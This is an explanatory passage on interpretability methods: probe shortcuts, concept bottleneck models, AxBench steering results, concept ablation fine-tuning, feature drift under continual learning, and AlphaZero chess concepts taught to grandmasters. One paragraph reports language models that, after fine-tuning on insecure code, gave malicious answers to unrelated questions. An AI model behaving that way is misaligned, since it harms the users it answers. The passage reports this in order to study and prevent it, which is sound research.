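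Plain probes can also learn a shortcut. In another task, Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes to tell text written by people from text written by ChatGPT. One autoencoder feature reached an AUROC of 0.82 although it responded mostly to full stops and other punctuation. In this collection, the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. When the researchers ran the plain probe on 2.8 million tokens of other text, it also responded most to punctuation. Neither probe would be much use on a collection where both kinds of text ended the same way.

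The autoencoder made the shortcut easier to find because its features already had descriptions. But the researchers also found it with the plain probe, by looking at the tokens that activated the probe most.

### Predicting through named concepts

With an autoencoder probe, the names come after training. A **concept bottleneck model**, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, starts with the names:

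1. People label the training pictures with concepts. For X-rays of knees, these might include bone spurs and a narrowed joint.
2. A network g learns to predict the concepts from a picture x.
3. A second model f learns to predict the answer, such as the severity of arthritis, from the concept values alone.

The whole prediction is

$$\hat{y} = f(g(x))$$

If a concept bottleneck model misses a bone spur, a doctor can correct that value and have the model recalculate its answer. Koh and colleagues found that such corrections made predictions more accurate. In a test on bird images, bottleneck models also did better than an ordinary network when the backgrounds changed.

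A boat detector that uses only the concepts "hull" and "mast" should recognise a boat on a trailer, provided the values for those concepts don't depend on water. Labelling a value "hull" doesn't guarantee this. If nearly all the hulls in training were on water, the value may partly measure water.

The concept values can also carry information that nobody intended, which researchers call leakage. Suppose g gives a hull a value of 0.90 on land and 0.95 on water. The second model, f, can then learn to use the difference, and a person who corrects both values to 1 removes a signal that f relied on. Rounding each value to 0 or 1 before it reaches f prevents this form of leakage, but may make the answer less accurate.

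Bottleneck models are useful for carrying human knowledge into a new task, but they provide little evidence about the concepts an ordinary network learns, because training forces them to use a given list of concepts.

### Changing what a model writes

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making a language model write about a given concept. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma-2 models. The concepts were the published descriptions of autoencoder features, so each had a corresponding feature.

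To steer the model, the researchers added a multiple of the concept's direction to its activity while it answered an ordinary instruction. Another language model then gave the answer 0, 1 or 2 points for each of three qualities: containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/\text{concept} + 1/\text{instruction} + 1/\text{fluency}}$$

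An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5, but one with 2, 2 and 0 points, such as a fluent essay on baseball that ignores the instruction, scores 0.

They also tested how well each method detects the concept in new text:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights | not tested | 0.615 |
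| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

Asking for the concept in the prompt was the best way to steer. The linear probe detected concepts about as well as the difference of means but steered less than half as well. This fits the earlier distinction between reading and writing directions, since the difference of means estimates the writing direction.

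The high detection scores warrant some caution, because a method that only counts words reached 0.914. In the training examples, GPT-4o-mini wrote all the texts that contained the concept, and the Gemma model under study wrote all those that didn't. A detector could learn GPT-4o-mini's style along with the concept, much as "water" got mixed into "boat". The test partly guards against this by including harder examples, in which GPT-4o-mini uses a related word in a different sense.

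The descriptions of the autoencoder's features were the main obstacle to detection. When the researchers chose a feature by how well it fitted labelled examples, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering didn't improve. ReFT-r1 steers fairly well with a single direction trained for that purpose, so the other methods' low scores don't mean that single directions are useless.

Later work has improved the autoencoder's result. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features of Gemma-2-9B with tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They named a feature "baseball", for example, if it was active on a large enough share of the words in posts tagged "baseball" and rarely in other posts. They kept up to 50 of the best matches from each forum, leaving out rare tags and features that seemed to have little effect on the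 output.

On several forums, steering with these features and names scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still below prompting. The names came from forum posts but predicted what the features did in answers to unrelated instructions, which is good evidence that they carry over. Filtering the features by their effects on the output made little difference, so their activity on the posts was enough to find ones that could steer.

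The comparison with LoRA is less convincing because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench, where the concepts were different and probably harder. Prompting also scored higher with the forum tags than with the old descriptions, so LoRA might have improved too. The score for including the concept is a fairer sign of progress, and there feature steering nearly matched prompting when both used the same tags.

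Asking the model for a text about baseball is still a better way to get one than steering a feature. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as a kind of controlled damage to the model, useful mainly for checking what a feature stands for.

### Changing what a model learns

Concept editing may be more useful during training, where a prompt can't determine what the model will learn from its examples. In 2025, researchers trained language models further on examples of insecure code. The models learned to write such code, but some also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The examples were consistent with both "write insecure code" and "behave badly in general".

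Helena Casademunt and colleagues (2025) proposed **concept ablation fine-tuning** to block the unwanted lesson:

1. Collect candidate directions, either autoencoder features or principal components of the activity.
2. Read the texts that activate each candidate most, and pick the directions that seem to represent the unwanted concept.
3. Remove those directions from the activity throughout the further training.
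4. Use the finished model normally, without removing anything.

For a direction u of length 1, removing it from an activation vector h gives

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

If a unit in the next layer computes the weighted sum w · h′, each training step changes w by some multiple of h′. Because h′ has no component along u, these steps can't change the unit's weight on u.

In the boat example, let u be (0, 1), the water direction. Removing the water component during training changes the vector for a boat on water from (1, 2) to (1, 0), so the unit can learn only from the boat. When that component is restored after training, the unit's weight on it is unchanged.

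With the insecure code, the method reduced malicious answers about tenfold, without new training examples and without making the models worse at the task they were trained on. Casademunt and colleagues also tested multiple-choice tasks in which a wanted and an unwanted cue always pointed to the same answer in training but to different answers in the test. Removing the unwanted concept could make a model follow the wanted cue.

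This is one of the clearest cases of an identified concept improving behaviour on new data. But someone has to know what the network shouldn't learn and find the right direction for it. If the supposed water direction were (0.6, 0.8), removing it during training would change the representation of a boat on a trailer from (1, 0) to (0.64, −0.48), so part of the boat information would be lost too. The network could also learn to represent water along a direction the researchers hadn't removed.

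### Whether concepts survive further training

Further training can also break codes already found. Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, trained an image network, ResNet-18, on several tasks in turn. They trained an autoencoder on the network's activity after the first task, then checked whether the same features still appeared for the same pictures after later tasks.

Many features seemed to vanish. A feature can seem to vanish because the network has moved it, however. Suppose that a wheel used to add (1, 0) to the activity and now adds (0, 1). The old feature reads 0 for every wheel, but swapping the two numbers restores it. Filus and colleagues looked for a linear map that would undo such changes, by minimising

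$$\lVert W h_{\text{new}} + b - h_{\text{old}} \rVert^2$$

over pictures from the first task. They then ran the old autoencoder on the mapped activity, using pictures they had held back.

Many of the missing features came back. The result depended on how the researchers had tried to protect the first task. One experiment divided CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs, into two tasks of five classes each:

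| Training method | Accuracy on first task | After the second task |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 93.3% | 66.9% |
| Replay: keep some old examples (DER++) | 93.4% | 85.6% |
| Distillation: keep the old outputs (LwF) | 91.4% | 90.8% |
| Protect important weights (EWC) | 72.3% | 46.1% |

Distillation preserved both accuracy and features well. In another experiment, with two tasks of 20 classes each, hardly any features were missing after the linear map. Accuracy fell much further with weight protection than with replay, but the missing features were easier to predict from the new activity. So a network can keep performing an old task while its internal concepts change, or retain much of the information even when its performance collapses.

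Filus and colleagues found no feature that was completely lost, but their standard for "lost" is very strict. A feature counted as lost only if the map didn't restore it and a classifier trained to predict it had an F1 score of exactly 0. A single correct detection is enough for a score above 0. Over ten tasks, the features became steadily harder to predict both without protection against forgetting and with replay, which suggests that the network loses some information.

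It's also unclear how much of the recovery depends on what the network retained from the first task. A network never trained on that task would still carry some information about wheels and fur, so a linear map might recover part of the old features from it too. Comparing the two networks would show how much the first task contributed.

Refitting requires pictures from the old task and the old network's activity for them, so someone who kept only the old direction couldn't calculate the map. The direction for sex in the gorilla network also moved during further training. In the last layer, the old and new directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25, although sex was about equally easy to read before and after. The old direction might still work to some degree, because quite different directions can sometimes be used to read the same concept, but researchers should test it again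 after every update.

### Teaching a model a new category

In *Seeing Before Naming*, Adineera and Kim (2026) taught a CLIP-style vision-language model to recognise categories whose names it handled poorly. Such a model turns a picture and a name into vectors and compares them. Adineera and Kim left the networks that produce these vectors unchanged and learned new vectors for the names from 16 pictures per category. They also adjusted each name's vector to its wording and to the pictures at hand.

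Accuracy averaged 46.74% across 14 subject areas, compared with 45.17% for the strongest earlier method that learns names. The difference ranged from a gain of 4.3 percentage points for plants to a loss of 0.1 for textures. In a separate test on five areas, leaving out the learned names lowered accuracy by 4.08 points, more than leaving out any other part.

This isn't evidence that an identified concept can carry knowledge to a new situation, because the researchers didn't identify any unit or direction inside the image network. Each learned name works as a direction, since the model compares it with the picture's final vector. But training created that direction for the new task, much as it creates the vector for a neologism. The method can attach names only to differences that the image network already represents.

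### Teaching chess concepts to people

The most direct attempt to teach people a network's concepts used AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that explain why AlphaZero chooses one sequence over another.

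They started with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. One version was considerably stronger (it could expect to score 68% of the points against the other) and came from later in training, so these positions were likely to involve something learned late. For each position, they compared the continuation AlphaZero chose with weaker ones it had considered, and looked for a direction v that separates them at every step:

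$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

Here z_t⁺ is the network's activation vector at step t of the chosen continuation, and z_t⁻ is the vector at the same step of a weaker continuation. Minimising the sum of the absolute weights favours directions that use few units. If AlphaZero's plan is to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

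The directions worked well on new positions for concepts that people had already labelled. The required inequality held 99% of the time for concepts about which pieces are on the board, and 92% of the time for a standard set of strategic ideas. It held only 76% of the time for the concepts that Stockfish, another chess program, uses to evaluate positions.

Most candidate directions were useless for teaching because they applied to only one position or stood for something people already knew. Schut and colleagues filtered the candidates in two stages.

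The first stage tested whether another network could learn each candidate concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the final version in positions showing the concept. It trained on some of these positions to match the final version's move preferences, and was then tested on others. For comparison, a second student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. In the published examples, the first student improved much more. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

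The second stage tested for novelty. The researchers tried to reconstruct each direction from the network's activity on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games, and separately on the same number from human games. They kept a direction only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction. This removed 27.1% of the remaining directions, so about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates survived both stages.

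The novelty test is indirect because it shows only that a direction fits the activity from AlphaZero's games better than the activity from human games. Strong players may know an idea that seldom comes up in their games, so the study with people was an important further check.

Four of the world's top grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in positions that showed the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for such positions, and finally tried to solve new ones. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often in the new positions than in the first ones.

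In one position, most players would keep attacking on the king's side by capturing a pawn or piece with the rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first rank to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues say that the concepts often combine familiar ideas in ways that go against traditional principles, and that the grandmasters showed in their comments that they understood the plans.

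The improvement is weak evidence because there were only four players. If each player had been equally likely to get better or worse by chance, all four would have improved one time in 16. There was also no control group, so the grandmasters might have improved because they got used to AlphaZero's style or the puzzle format, or because the later positions happened to be easier for them. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's moves in random positions, as the second student network did. The test also measured agreement with AlphaZero on selected positions, and closer agreement may not lead to better results in ordinary games.

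The four grandmasters learned from chess positions selected using the directions, and had to work out for themselves what the positions had in common. They never saw the directions or any names for the concepts. This avoids having to name a concept for which people have no word, but it makes it hard to tell whether the players learned the same concept as AlphaZero, or even as each other.
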